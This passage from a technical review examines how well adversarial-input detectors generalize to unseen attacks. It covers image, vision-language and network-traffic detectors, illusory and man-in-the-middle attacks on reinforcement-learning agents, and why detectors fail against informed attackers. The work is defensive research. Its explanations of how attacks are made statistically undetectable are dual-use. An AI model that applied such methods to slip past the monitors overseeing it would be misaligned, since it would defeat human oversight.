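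A designer can estimate which case applies by finding the steps at which one wrong action would be harmful and hard to reverse. If there are few such steps, the designer can apply Ghafouri and colleagues' variable threshold to them. This helps only if the detector can respond to one or two altered observations, since a detector that relies on a long window or a slowly rising sum would still respond too late.

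## Attack types absent from training

A brief attack can succeed because it gives the detector little evidence. An unfamiliar type of attack can alter every observation in an episode without triggering an alarm, because the detector's score doesn't depend on what the attack changes.

### What a detector learns from labelled attacks

Suppose a detector measures how grainy each camera frame is and how far its edges lean from their usual directions. In clean frames, both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they vary independently. The designer has sample frames from one attack family, A, which adds fine noise that raises the graininess by 4 and does not change the edges.

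The best linear detector for these samples weights each feature by the difference between its attacked and clean averages, divided by its variance. Graininess gets a weight of 4 and edges get 0, so the score depends only on graininess. With a graininess threshold of 2.33, the detector flags 1% of clean frames and 95% of family A.

Family B tilts the picture slightly, which shifts the edge feature by 4 and leaves the graininess unchanged. Its frames lie as far from clean frames as family A's do, but the detector flags 1% of them, the same rate as for clean frames.

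Training correctly gives edges almost no weight, because in the labelled samples they carry no information about attacks and would only add random variation to the score. More samples of family A would bring that weight even closer to zero. Metzen and colleagues found that a detector trained on one attack also caught similar and weaker ones, which is consistent with this explanation, since similar attacks presumably change the same features.

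Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, prove that if an attack moves a picture's features far enough, a flat boundary can separate the clean picture from its attacked copy. This does not show that a detector can catch attack types absent from its training. The proof uses a different boundary for each pair, placed halfway between the two and at right angles to the line joining them, but a detector must use one boundary for all pictures and all attacks.

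### What a model of normal inputs adds

A designer can avoid depending on family A by modelling only clean frames. In the example, the natural score is the squared distance from the clean average, which is the sum of the two squared features. A threshold of 9.21 gives an FPR of 1%. The table compares the two detectors on four attacks.

| Attack | Shift in graininess | Shift in edges | Caught by the detector trained on A | Caught by distance from normal |
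| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: fine noise | 4 | 0 | 95% | 87% |
| B: slight tilt | 0 | 4 | 1% | 87% |
| C: small change to both | 1 | 1 | 9% | 8% |
| D: replayed old frame | 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |

The distance score detects B as easily as A. It misses most of C, which stays within the normal range of clean frames. It can't detect D, because neither feature measures a frame's age.

The distance score also catches fewer attacks from family A than the trained detector does, because its threshold has to allow for random variation in the edges. It catches fewer still as the number of features grows. With 100 independent features and the same shift of 4 in one of them, it would catch only about 12% of attacked frames at an FPR of 1%. So a designer who models normal inputs still has to decide what to measure, and that decision favours some attacks over others. This is one reason to expect that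 no single detector is best on every fault, as the lunar-lander benchmark found.

### Leaving attack families out

To measure how well a detector handles unfamiliar attacks, a tester has to withhold some attack families from its designer. The designer uses the remaining families and clean data for training and for every design choice. The tester then uses separate clean inputs to set the threshold at a chosen FPR, and only afterward runs the held-out families and records the TPR and FPR. It also helps to compare this TPR with the TPR for the same family when it is included in training, since a low rate might only mean that the attack is hard to detect.

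Detecting attacks that were included in training is much easier than detecting unseen ones. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) records which parts of an image classifier respond to a picture and how strongly, turns the record into a graph, and trains a second network to recognise the graphs of attacked pictures. When the second network was trained on six attacks together and tested on each of them, its accuracy was at least 99.75%. Ben Hmida and Khan state that this doesn't test generalization to unseen attacks.

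In a stricter test, the detector was trained on three attacks that use the classifier's internal details and evaluated on three that don't, and then the groups were swapped. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, it caught between 93% and 100% of the unseen attacks.

These figures are less certain than they look. They change in steps of 3.33 percentage points, which suggests about 30 images of each kind per test. With 30 clean images, an FPR of 1% can only mean no false alarms, and the true rate could be nearly 10%. Measures of this type also set the threshold from the test scores, not from earlier clean data. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the common limit of 8/255, so they may have been unusually easy to detect.

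Computing time is another obstacle for agents. In Ben Hmida and Khan's measurements, building the graph for one small picture took 16 to 21 seconds on average.

### Results on images

Yang and colleagues reduce each picture to 51 numbers, most of which describe its frequencies and the strength and direction of its edges. A small classifier uses these numbers to label the picture as clean or attacked. The attacked pictures come from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) and DAmageNet. C&W searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and DAmageNet is a ready-made collection of adversarial pictures.

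Only 12 of the 16 combinations of training and test attacks described as disjoint are actually disjoint. The other four use a test set that mixes all four attacks, including the one used for training. Among the disjoint pairs, the results depend heavily on which attacks are paired. A small neural network trained on C&W was 99.0% accurate on FGSM and 99.3% on PGD, but only 86.2% on DAmageNet. The other two kinds of classifier, when trained on C&W, also stayed below 90% on DAmageNet.

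Because the test sets held equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, an accuracy of 86.2% could mean that the detector missed 28% of the attacks, flagged 28% of the clean pictures, or made a mix of both errors. Yang and colleagues report no detection rates at a fixed false positive rate.

The quantization-based detector of Kaul and colleagues was tested on a more varied set of held-out attacks. It rounds each pixel value up or down to a prime number, according to a secret list of bits. For example, a value of 0.38 is scaled to 38 and then rounded to 37 or 41. The detector then compares a picture's neighbours among the rounded pictures with its neighbours in the classifier's own features. Another classifier, trained on labelled attacks, uses the mismatch to decide whether the picture is adversarial.

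For the cross-attack test, Kaul and colleagues trained only on FGSM and PGD. The held-out attacks were C&W, Square (which tries random changes and keeps those that work), a spatial attack (which rotates and shifts the picture) and a patch attack (which replaces part of it). The table gives the share of attacked pictures caught. The FPR in brackets is calculated from the published accuracies, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures.

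| Held-out attack | Kaul and colleagues | Feature Squeezing | Mahalanobis distance | MagNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C&W | 100% (5%) | 90% (10%) | 51% (9%) | 45% (25%) |
| Square | 98% (11%) | 99% (10%) | 85% (9%) | 15% (25%) |
| Spatial | 99% (8%) | 95% (10%) | 80% (8%) | 21% (25%) |
| Patch | 100% (10%) | 89% (10%) | 90% (8%) | 15% (25%) |

After training only on gradient attacks, the detector caught at least 98% of rotations and patches, which is impressive. But it also flagged 5% to 11% of clean images. At a false positive rate of 10% per frame, a camera running at 20 frames a second would produce two false alarms a second. The test doesn't show how many attacks the detector would catch at a false positive rate of 1%. Feature Squeezing, which checks whether smoothing a picture changes the classifier's answer, did about as well on the Square attack. The accuracies move in half-point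 steps, which suggests about 200 pictures per test, so a one-point difference means little.

MagNet, at 15%, flagged a larger share of clean pictures than of attacked ones, so it did worse than random guessing. The choice of FGSM and PGD as training attacks can't explain this, because MagNet is an autoencoder that trains only on clean pictures. Its reconstruction error probably changes little under these attacks, as with attack D in the example. The baseline figures also need some caution, because Kaul and colleagues report accuracies of both 44.4% and 91.9% for MagNet on the Square attack in what appears to be the same ordinary test.

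A detector can miss a familiar attack when it targets a different classifier. Kaul and colleagues trained detectors on attacks against one network and tested them on attacks against another. Their own detector still caught 93% to 99% of the attacks, but the Mahalanobis detector caught 21% of PGD attacks, down from 95% on the original network.

The detector's speed and the limited results on natural corruption limit how far these findings apply to agents. The detector takes 0.12 seconds per picture, more than two steps of a controller that acts 20 times a second, while Feature Squeezing takes 0.005 seconds. Kaul and colleagues conclude that natural corruption doesn't cause false alarms. They refer to a benchmark that includes fog, snow and motion blur but give results only for Gaussian noise, on which the detector was 96% accurate.

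### Fixing the threshold on clean pictures

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) comes closer to the stricter test because the threshold of its detector, SAEgis, depends only on clean pictures. SAEgis is designed for vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the model's internal signals from a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. Its designers compared 800 clean pictures with 100 attacked ones and selected the 256 features whose activity rose most under attack. The score is the number of these features that are active, averaged over the parts of the picture. The designers used another 100 clean pictures to set the threshold for a target FPR of 2%.

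The designers selected features with an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested on two stronger ones, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The table shows the share of M-Attack images detected in three collections, two of everyday images (NIPS17 and LLaVA) and one of medical images. "Seen" means the designers built the detector using M-Attack, and "unseen" means they used SSA-CWA. The dense detector is a simpler baseline that compares the model's raw internal signals with the average signals for clean and attacked images.

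| Detector | NIPS17, seen | NIPS17, unseen | LLaVA, seen | LLaVA, unseen | Medical, seen | Medical, unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAEgis, one late layer | 95% | 35% | 86% | 58% | 79% | 30% |
| SAEgis, three layers | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 91% | 90% |
| Dense, one late layer | 87% | 4% | 88% | 35% | 86% | 88% |
| Dense, three layers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 88% |

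A detector using one late layer caught 95% of M-Attack images when its training included that attack, but 35% when it did not. As in the two-feature example, the designers had used SSA-CWA to choose features, and M-Attack activates those features much less clearly. A detector using an early layer, which responds to fine textures, still caught 83% to 98% of the unseen attack. Averaging the scores from three layers removed almost all of the loss, even for the simple baseline, so the gain came from measuring more of the image's effects on the model, not from the sparse features.

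The held-out attacks had influenced the detector's design. The designers had compared nine positions in the model using FOA-Attack images and kept the three that worked best. M-Attack activates nearly the same features as FOA-Attack, so neither attack was truly new to the three-layer version.

The same study also tested the detectors on a new collection of pictures while keeping the attack the same. The main problem was false positives. SAEgis with three layers, built on medical images and tested on NIPS17, had a worst-case FPR of about 22%, calculated from its precision and TPR, against a target of 2%. The dense three-layer baseline, also built on medical images, flagged about 96% of clean LLaVA pictures. No test changed both the attack and the pictures, although a deployed detector could easily face both changes at once.

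The designers also tried the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a score, which would have needed no attacked pictures. The error hardly differed between clean and attacked pictures, so they dropped it.

### Results on network traffic

The most thorough test of unseen attack families comes from another field, network security. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) studied detectors of attacks in network traffic. Each input summarises one connection in 82 numbers, such as packet sizes and timings. The attacks are malicious connections, such as password guessing, rather than small changes to harmless ones, so their families can differ from each other far more than FGSM differs from PGD.

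Zaro had planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and added unseen families only as a check. The altered attacks proved a poor substitute because they were much easier to detect than the unseen families. With alterations that at most roughly doubled a typical feature, the four trained detectors still caught between 91% and 99.7% of known attacks in the worst case. For families absent from training, they caught between 23% and 76% on average.

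Zaro retrained the detectors on harmless traffic and five of the six attack families, leaving out each family in turn. He then set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 1% on separate harmless traffic. He repeated everything with five random seeds, which changed the data samples and the starting state of the models. He also trained two additional detectors, an isolation forest and an autoencoder, on harmless traffic only. The table gives the average share of each unseen family that the detectors caught.

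| Unseen family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denial of service | 99% | 98% | 4% | 4% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Port scan | 48% | 10% | 6% | 7% | 61% | 18% |
| Password guessing | 57% | 4% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnet | 94% | 21% | 29% | 18% | 2% | 5% |
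| Web attack | 59% | 9% | 16% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

All four trained detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families in their training data. But XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, caught only 10% of port scans and 4% of password-guessing attacks when those families were absent from its training data.

A detector trained on one attack family may catch a similar family it hasn't seen, but the reverse doesn't always hold. Every trained detector caught unseen distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target from many machines, probably because they resemble the ordinary denial-of-service attacks in the training data. When the ordinary attacks were left out of training instead, the two neural networks caught only 4% of them, even though they had been trained on the distributed kind.

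Detection rates varied widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. The transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet traffic with one seed and none with the other four. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of port scans with two seeds and 23% to 26% with the other three. If connections in a family have nearly identical features, they also get nearly identical scores, so a slight change in the trained model could move the whole family across the threshold. Zaro doesn't test this explanation, but whatever the cause, one good result on an unseen family may be luck. The botnet figures are also based on only 221 connections per seed and the web-attack figures on 32.

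On a second dataset, with three of the detectors and three seeds, the two tree-based detectors caught more attacks from unseen families than on the first dataset (83% and 71% on average), while the convolutional network caught a similar share (29%). The loss therefore varies with the data and the detector, but every detector still caught fewer unseen attacks than altered known ones.

### High AUROC with almost no detections

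The two detectors trained on harmless traffic had high average AUROCs, 0.88 for the isolation forest and 0.90 for the autoencoder. But at an FPR of 1%, the isolation forest caught an average of 10.5% of the attacks and the autoencoder 4.6%.

A few unusual clean inputs can push the threshold above the attacks' scores, as with PEDM on the lunar lander. Suppose 95 of 100 clean inputs score below 2, the other five score about 8, and every attacked input scores 5. The AUROC is 0.95, but an FPR of 1% requires a threshold of about 8, which no attack reaches. At an FPR of 5%, the threshold can drop to 4, so the detector catches every attack.

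Zaro's autoencoder performed similarly on web attacks, with an AUROC of 0.951 but no detections. He attributes this to the many unusual connections in harmless traffic, since an attack has to look stranger than nearly all of them to raise an alarm. The same can happen with a detector trained on other attacks. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught only 10% of them.

A simple bound shows how little an AUROC guarantees. At an FPR of α, the TPR can be as low as

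1 − (1 − AUROC) / α,

or zero if this is negative. For α = 1%, an AUROC of 0.99 therefore guarantees nothing. An AUROC of 0.995 guarantees a TPR of 50%, and 0.999 guarantees 90%. For an agent's detector with the FPR of 0.00002 per step from the earlier example, even an AUROC of 0.9999 guarantees nothing. Most detectors do better than this worst case, but only a measurement at the chosen threshold can show by how much.

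A detector's threshold can also be wrong for a new attack even when its scores rank attacked inputs above clean ones almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues' neural network, trained on C&W and tested on DAmageNet, had an AUROC of 0.992 but an accuracy of only 86.2%. If clean and attacked scores had followed normal distributions with equal spread, the best threshold would have given an accuracy of about 96%. The threshold learned from C&W was in the wrong place for DAmageNet. A designer could correct it using DAmageNet samples, but would have no such samples for an unseen attack.

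### Detectors that need no attack samples

If every set of training attacks is incomplete, a designer might try to do without one. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that does this using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The detector measures how well a picture matches ten captions, such as "An image with noise" and "An image that contains tampering", and combines the ten values into one score, with weights chosen using only 200 clean pictures. It needs neither attacked pictures nor access to the classifier it protects, and it takes 9 milliseconds per picture, which is fast enough for a controller with 50 milliseconds per step.

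Krakover and colleagues tested seven attacks against four classifiers. They report that their detector had the best average AUROC of the methods compared for three classifiers and the second best for the fourth. Because they score the detector by AUROC, its detection rate at a low FPR is unknown, and the network-traffic results show that the two measures can differ widely.

A detector built without attack samples can still be more sensitive to some attacks than to others. Before settling on captions, Krakover and colleagues tried a simpler score based on where increasingly strong perturbations move a picture in CLIP's internal space. Its AUROC was 0.94 for FGSM but only 0.66 for C&W and 0.67 for DeepFool, another attack that searches for a very small change. With captions, these two attacks remained the hardest to separate from clean pictures. Both stay close to normal inputs, like attack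 C in the two-feature example.

Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the caption score weights the ten values by the direction in which clean pictures differ most from one another. The score can work if that direction runs from clean-looking to corrupted-looking pictures, but then a grainy photograph from a cheap camera may score high too. An attack that changed the ten values in some other direction would barely affect the score.

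Attacks still influenced the design. Krakover and colleagues left out one caption because it separated clean and attacked pictures poorly, even though it was similar in meaning to two they kept. They also compared several ways of combining the values and kept the one that performed best. These choices use far less information about attacks than training does, but they could favour the seven attacks in the test.

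### How unfamiliar the held-out attacks were

The favourable results mostly concern attacks related to the training attacks. FGSM and PGD both follow the classifier's gradient, so a detector trained on one has a good chance of catching the other. Kaul and colleagues' rotations and patches are stronger evidence because they change a picture differently from the training attacks. The network families differ even more, and most detectors failed on most of them. This pattern fits the two-feature example, since detection should last as long as the new attack changes something the detector already measures.

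In network traffic, a detector with near-perfect results on known attacks, and even on altered versions of them, can still miss almost all attacks from a new family. These results can't be used to estimate how many image attacks a detector would miss, because the inputs, attacks and detectors are all different. But nobody has ruled out a similar failure for images by testing a comparably wide range of attacks at a low, fixed FPR.

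None of the held-out attacks in these tests was designed to exploit what the detector ignores. An attacker who knows the detector can look for such a gap.

None of the six studies tests an agent that acts step by step. The closest evidence for robots comes from Wang and colleagues' phantom arm, on which most of the vision-only detectors did barely better than chance.

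## What a better-trained detector would still miss

Adding examples of every missed attack family to the training data wouldn't help against an attacker who gives altered observations the same statistics as clean ones, because the examples would contain nothing for the detector to learn. It may also not be enough against an attacker who knows the detector and searches for inputs that it gets wrong.

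### When attacked and clean observations have the same distribution

Let P be the distribution of clean observation sequences and Q the distribution of attacked ones. However a detector computes its score, it ends up flagging some set A of sequences. Its FPR is P(A), the probability that a clean sequence falls in the set, and its TPR is Q(A). The total variation distance is the largest gap that any set can produce:

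TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|,

where the sum runs over all possible sequences s. For every detector, therefore,

TPR − FPR ≤ TV(P, Q).

If the total variation distance between the distributions of benign and attack sequences is 0.1, a detector with a false positive rate (FPR) of 3% catches at most 13% of attacks. If the distance is zero, the true positive rate equals the FPR, and flagging sequences at random would work just as well. More training data can help a designer find the best set of sequences to flag, but it can't increase the distance between the two distributions.

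*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which the total variation distance can be exactly zero. An episode starts in state X with probability 1/3 or state Y with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state, takes one action, and earns an average reward of 1 if nobody interferes. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the reward to 0, but the agent then sees X in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, so the distance is 1/3. One episode isn't enough to reveal this attack reliably, but over 100 episodes the agent would see X about 67 times instead of 33. A detector that raised an alarm when X appeared more than 50 times would almost never be wrong.

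A more careful attacker misreports X every time and Y half the time. The agent then sees X with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and Y with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, exactly as in clean episodes. A detector that sees only observations could not detect this attack, no matter how many episodes it saw. The attack does less damage, however, because reporting Y truthfully half the time leaves the agent an average reward of 1/6.

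### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues extend this idea to whole episodes. An illusory attack lowers the agent's reward as far as possible while keeping the Kullback-Leibler divergence between clean and attacked sequences below a limit κ. If the divergence is zero and the attack still changes something, they call it a perfect illusory attack. The attacker may act at random and may use the true state and the agent's past observations and actions.

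For a positive κ, Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(κ/2), so if κ = 0.02 per episode, no detector's TPR can exceed its FPR by more than 0.1 on a single episode. But divergences add up across independent episodes. After 100 such episodes the total is 2, and the inequality no longer rules out reliable detection. Only a perfect illusory attack, where κ = 0, remains undetectable over any number of episodes.

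The sequences in this definition contain the agent's actions as well as its observations, so a detector that uses the actions, as visual foresight does, still can't detect a perfect illusory attack.

Franzmeyer and colleagues built perfect attacks for four simulated machines by exploiting symmetry. A pole on a cart, for instance, is as likely to start leaning left as right. The attacker reports the mirror image of the true starting position to the agent, then simulates how that imaginary pole would respond to the agent's real actions. The agent balances the imaginary pole while the real one falls. Each reported observation follows correctly from the one before, unlike the delayed observations on the lunar lander.

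They also trained attackers with reinforcement learning under a limit on detectability. These learned illusory attacks, and an ordinary learned attack without that limit, could change scaled observations by up to 0.2 in Euclidean distance per step. The detector was PEDM, which had the highest AUROC on the lunar lander, with a CUSUM rule set for an FPR of 3% per episode. Each cell below gives the share of episodes flagged, followed by the agent's average reward.

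| Machine | No attack | Ordinary learned attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 3.2%, 500 | 100%, 9 | 3.7%, 11 | 3.1%, 30 |
| Pendulum | 3.2%, −189 | 100%, −1,387 | 3.6%, −980 | 3.0%, −1,205 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%, 2,595 | 100%, −1,644 | 0%, −241 | 2.9%, 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%, 958 | 95.6%, −762 | 1.6%, −261 | 3.1%, 679 |

The detector flagged nearly every episode with the ordinary attack, but hardly any more illusory episodes than clean ones. For the perfect attacks, this result follows from theory. The learned attacks have no such guarantee, and the HalfCheetah figures suggest that a different detector could catch them. The detector flagged 3.1% of clean episodes there and 0% of attacked ones. With 1,000 episodes per test, that difference is too large to be chance, so the attacked episodes must have scored differently from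 clean ones, probably because they looked too predictable. A detector that also flags unusually low scores, like that of Yun and colleagues, might catch them.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed ten graduate students short clips of the pendulum and the cart. The students first watched a clean video, then judged whether each clip showed the same system. They called 34% of the clean clips suspicious, 81% of those with the ordinary attack, and 32% of those with a learned illusory attack. The difference between 34% and 32% isn't statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that people can't tell clean clips from illusory attacks, because with about 120 judgements of each type, a real difference of ten percentage points would probably have gone undetected. The students also hadn't been told to look for an attack.

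An illusory attack requires far more knowledge than adding noise to a picture. The attacker needs the true state, the agent's actions and an accurate model of how the machine responds to them. Learning the attack also requires practice against the agent's policy, which took Franzmeyer and colleagues 10 to 20 hours of computation per machine. A perfect illusory attack needs no practice, but it works only if the starting distribution is symmetrical and the attacker can replace the whole observation at every step. The observations in these tests contained at most 17 numbers. To attack a robot with a camera in the same way, an attacker would have to produce a convincing false video that responds to the robot's movements in real time.

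The argument fails if the attacker can't reach one of the sensors, because the distributions then have to match for all the data together. That is why joint readings exposed the phantom arm, and watermarked commands can help too. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software alone may be insufficient and call for protecting the hardware that carries the observations. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, 2025) extends this kind of attack to training, using random changes that leave the agent little or no information about its true environment.

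### Comparing observations with expected rewards

In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Rani and Franceschetti (2026) consider an attacker who first watches a machine to learn how it responds to actions. The attacker then feeds the agent imaginary states from the learned model while steering the real machine towards failure. If the model is slightly wrong, the sequences of states it produces will be slightly wrong too, and Rani and Franceschetti use the agent's knowledge of rewards to find these errors.

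The agent in their study has no model of the machine. It has learned only a value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total future reward, with each further step discounted by a factor γ below 1. Correct values satisfy the Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ V(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state and V(s′) the value of the best action there. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, the detector computes the deviation

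d = Q(s, a) − r − γ V(s′)

and averages it over all visits to that pair. Chance makes single deviations large, but over many visits their average should settle near zero if the agent's values are accurate and the reported states are genuine.

The agent's values are never exact. If each is wrong by at most ē, the average on clean data can settle up to (1 + γ)ē from zero, so the detector uses that as its threshold. It raises an alarm if the average for any pair with enough visits is further from zero than the threshold.

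Suppose an action leads to state G with probability 0.8 and state H with probability 0.2. G brings a reward of 1 and has a value of 10, H brings 0 and has a value of 5, and γ = 0.5. The correct value of the action is

0.8 × (1 + 5) + 0.2 × (0 + 2.5) = 5.3.

If the attacker's model has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the reported states give an average of only 4.6, which shifts the deviation by 0.7. With ē = 0.2, the threshold is 0.3. Errors in the agent's own values can offset at most 0.3 of that shift, so the average deviation under attack is at least 0.4 and the detector eventually raises an alarm. With a more accurate model of 0.7 and 0.3, the shift is 0.35, and the average deviation could be as low as 0.05, which is below the threshold.

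In general, let Φ be the smallest such shift over all pairs of state and action. Rani and Franceschetti prove that their detector is guaranteed to detect the attack without false alarms, with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow, if and only if

Φ > 2(1 + γ)ē.

Informally, the guarantee requires the attacker to know the machine less well than the agent knows its values. This condition is demanding because Φ is zero if the attacker models even one pair correctly. The detector might still catch that attacker through another pair, but the guarantee no longer applies, because the agent might keep visiting the pair that the attacker models correctly.

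The result is consistent with the limit set by total variation distance. In this analysis, the rewards during an attack depend on the reported states rather than the true ones, so an attacker with a perfect model also produces the right rewards. The detector also can't detect errors that don't affect value. If two next states bring the same reward and have the same value, an attacker can report one in place of the other without changing the average. A reward measured independently of the reported states, such as the number of parcels a robot has actually delivered, would be stronger evidence.

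Rani and Franceschetti extend the guarantee to attacks that start late, but only as the number of visits grows without bound, because the clean visits at the start then carry less and less weight in the average. With a shift of 0.7, a threshold of 0.3 and accurate values, 1,000 clean visits must be followed by 750 attacked visits to the same pair before the average crosses the threshold. CUSUM avoids this delay because its sum cannot fall below zero. Even with no clean visits beforehand, chance variation means it takes about 165 attacked visits in this example for the average to lie three standard errors above the threshold.

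For an intermittent attack, the shift shrinks in proportion to ν, the long-run share of steps attacked, so the condition becomes νΦ > 2(1 + γ)ē. In the example, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who attacks less than 86% of the time. It also doesn't cover any attack that stops for good, because the long-run share is then zero. The guarantee applies only in the limit of unlimited data, so it is of little use for a robot that could hit something within a second.

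Rani and Franceschetti show that the agent's training time must also grow in proportion to the attacker's learning time, multiplied by (1 + γ)² / (1 − γ)³. This factor is about 9 for γ = 0.4, the value in their simulation, and nearly 4 million for γ = 0.99, which gives distant rewards much more weight.

The simulation was a small random walk with 11 positions and three actions. After 5,000 training steps for the agent and 1,000 for the attacker, the largest average deviation exceeded the threshold only under attack. Rani and Franceschetti leave the extension to continuous observations for future work. A robot with continuous joint readings almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the detector would have almost no repeated visits to average.

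### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

An attacker can fool a particular detector without matching the distribution of clean inputs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten early detectors, including one by Metzen and colleagues, and found that all ten failed against attackers who targeted them.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a reason to expect these failures. It proves that a detector that withstands every perturbation up to distance e can be turned into a classifier that withstands every perturbation up to e/2. Researchers have tried for years to build such classifiers, with limited success, and many turned to detection because it seemed easier.

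The proof treats the classifier and its detector as one system, which either accepts a picture and labels it or rejects it. The system is robust at distance e on a clean picture x if it accepts x with the correct label, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every picture within distance e of x. The new classifier, which must always give a label, handles a possibly altered picture z as follows:

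1. Run the original system on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all pictures within e/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return that picture's label.
3. If there is no such picture, return a random label.

Suppose the original system is robust at distance e on x, and z lies within e/2 of x. If the system accepts z, the label is correct, because z is well within distance e. If it rejects z, the search in step 2 must succeed, because x itself lies within e/2 of z and the system accepts x. The search might find some other picture w first. By the triangle inequality,

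d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e,

so w is also within distance e of x, and any picture there that the system accepts has the correct label. The new classifier therefore gives the right answer for every z within e/2 of x.

For example, suppose images are points on a line, x = 0 is a picture of a cat, and e = 8. The system labels everything from −3 to 3 as a cat, rejects all other points up to a distance of 8 from x, and labels 9 as a dog. An attacker submits z = 4, which the system rejects. The search then covers the points from 0 to 8, where the only label it can find is "cat". If the attacker were allowed to submit z = 5, the search would reach 9 and might return "dog", which is why the guarantee ends at e/2.

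False positives matter because the search relies on the system accepting x. If it rejects the clean picture, it might also reject everything nearby, and the new classifier would have to guess. Without this requirement, a system could be "robust" by rejecting every picture. Tramèr therefore counts a rejected clean picture as an error, and bounds the share of pictures on which a system isn't robust by

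FPR + FNR + clean error,

where FNR is the share of attacks missed and clean error is the share of clean pictures that the classifier mislabels. For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported in 2021 that a CIFAR-10 detector had an FPR of 20%, an FNR of 19% and a clean error of 5% at a Euclidean distance of 4. The system should then be robust on at least 56% of pictures, and so should the new classifier at a distance of 2. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of managed 10%.

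The new classifier is impractical because its search takes too long. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can rise or fall by up to 4 of the 255 brightness steps, there are about 10²⁹³¹ pictures to check. A gradient-based search is faster, but with a neural network it may miss an accepted picture.

### What the reduction says about published detectors

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. The table shows four detectors for CIFAR-10, proposed by Ma and Liu (2019), Lee and colleagues (2018), Miller and colleagues (2019) and Roth and colleagues (2019).

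| Detector | Distance e | Robust accuracy implied for a classifier at e/2 | Best known classifier at e/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and Liu | 4/255, largest change | at least 96% | 85% |
| Lee and colleagues | 20/255, largest change | at least 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues | 2.9, Euclidean | at least 75% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | 8/255, largest change | at least 66% | 79% |

Known classifiers can achieve only the last of these. For the others, either the researchers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification, or their detectors were weaker than they appeared.

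The implied classifiers would be impractically slow, but Tramèr argues that they would be nearly as surprising as fast ones. Slow classifiers might well be more robust, but according to Tramèr, nobody knows how to gain robustness from extra computation. Existing methods already classify perturbed copies of the CIFAR-10 training pictures with 100% accuracy but fail on new pictures, which suggests that they need more training data. The reduction would produce a robust classifier without any additional data. This argument rests on current experience and is not a proof.

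The reduction doesn't prove that any of the 12 detectors fails. Most of their designers tested only a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates for the worst possible attack. A paper that claims only to detect those attacks may be correct. The reduction also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and patch size, the usual measure for adversarial patches, doesn't obey it.

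Detection can still be useful despite this result. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at distance e/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at distance e. The option to reject inputs can therefore double the distance a system withstands. Systems with mathematically proven robustness fit this pattern closely. The best such classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and the best detector had 37% at 8/255.

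Tramèr doesn't discuss agents, but the same steps work for a detector that judges each observation separately if "acceptable action" replaces "correct label". A designer whose detector appears to withstand large perturbations should then ask why nobody can build a policy that withstands perturbations half as large.

### Detectors trained against informed attackers

A designer can train a detector against informed attackers. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) do this in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* with a method called RADAR, which assumes that the attacker knows every detail of the classifier and the detector. During training, they repeatedly generate pictures that fool both and adjust the detector to catch them, leaving the classifier unchanged. They report that this significantly improved detection of informed attacks on three collections of pictures and with six detector architectures.

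Lapid and colleagues are only partly right to argue that leaving the classifier alone avoids the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean pictures. The classifier's own accuracy can't fall, but a more sensitive detector may reject more clean pictures, which is also a failure for the user.

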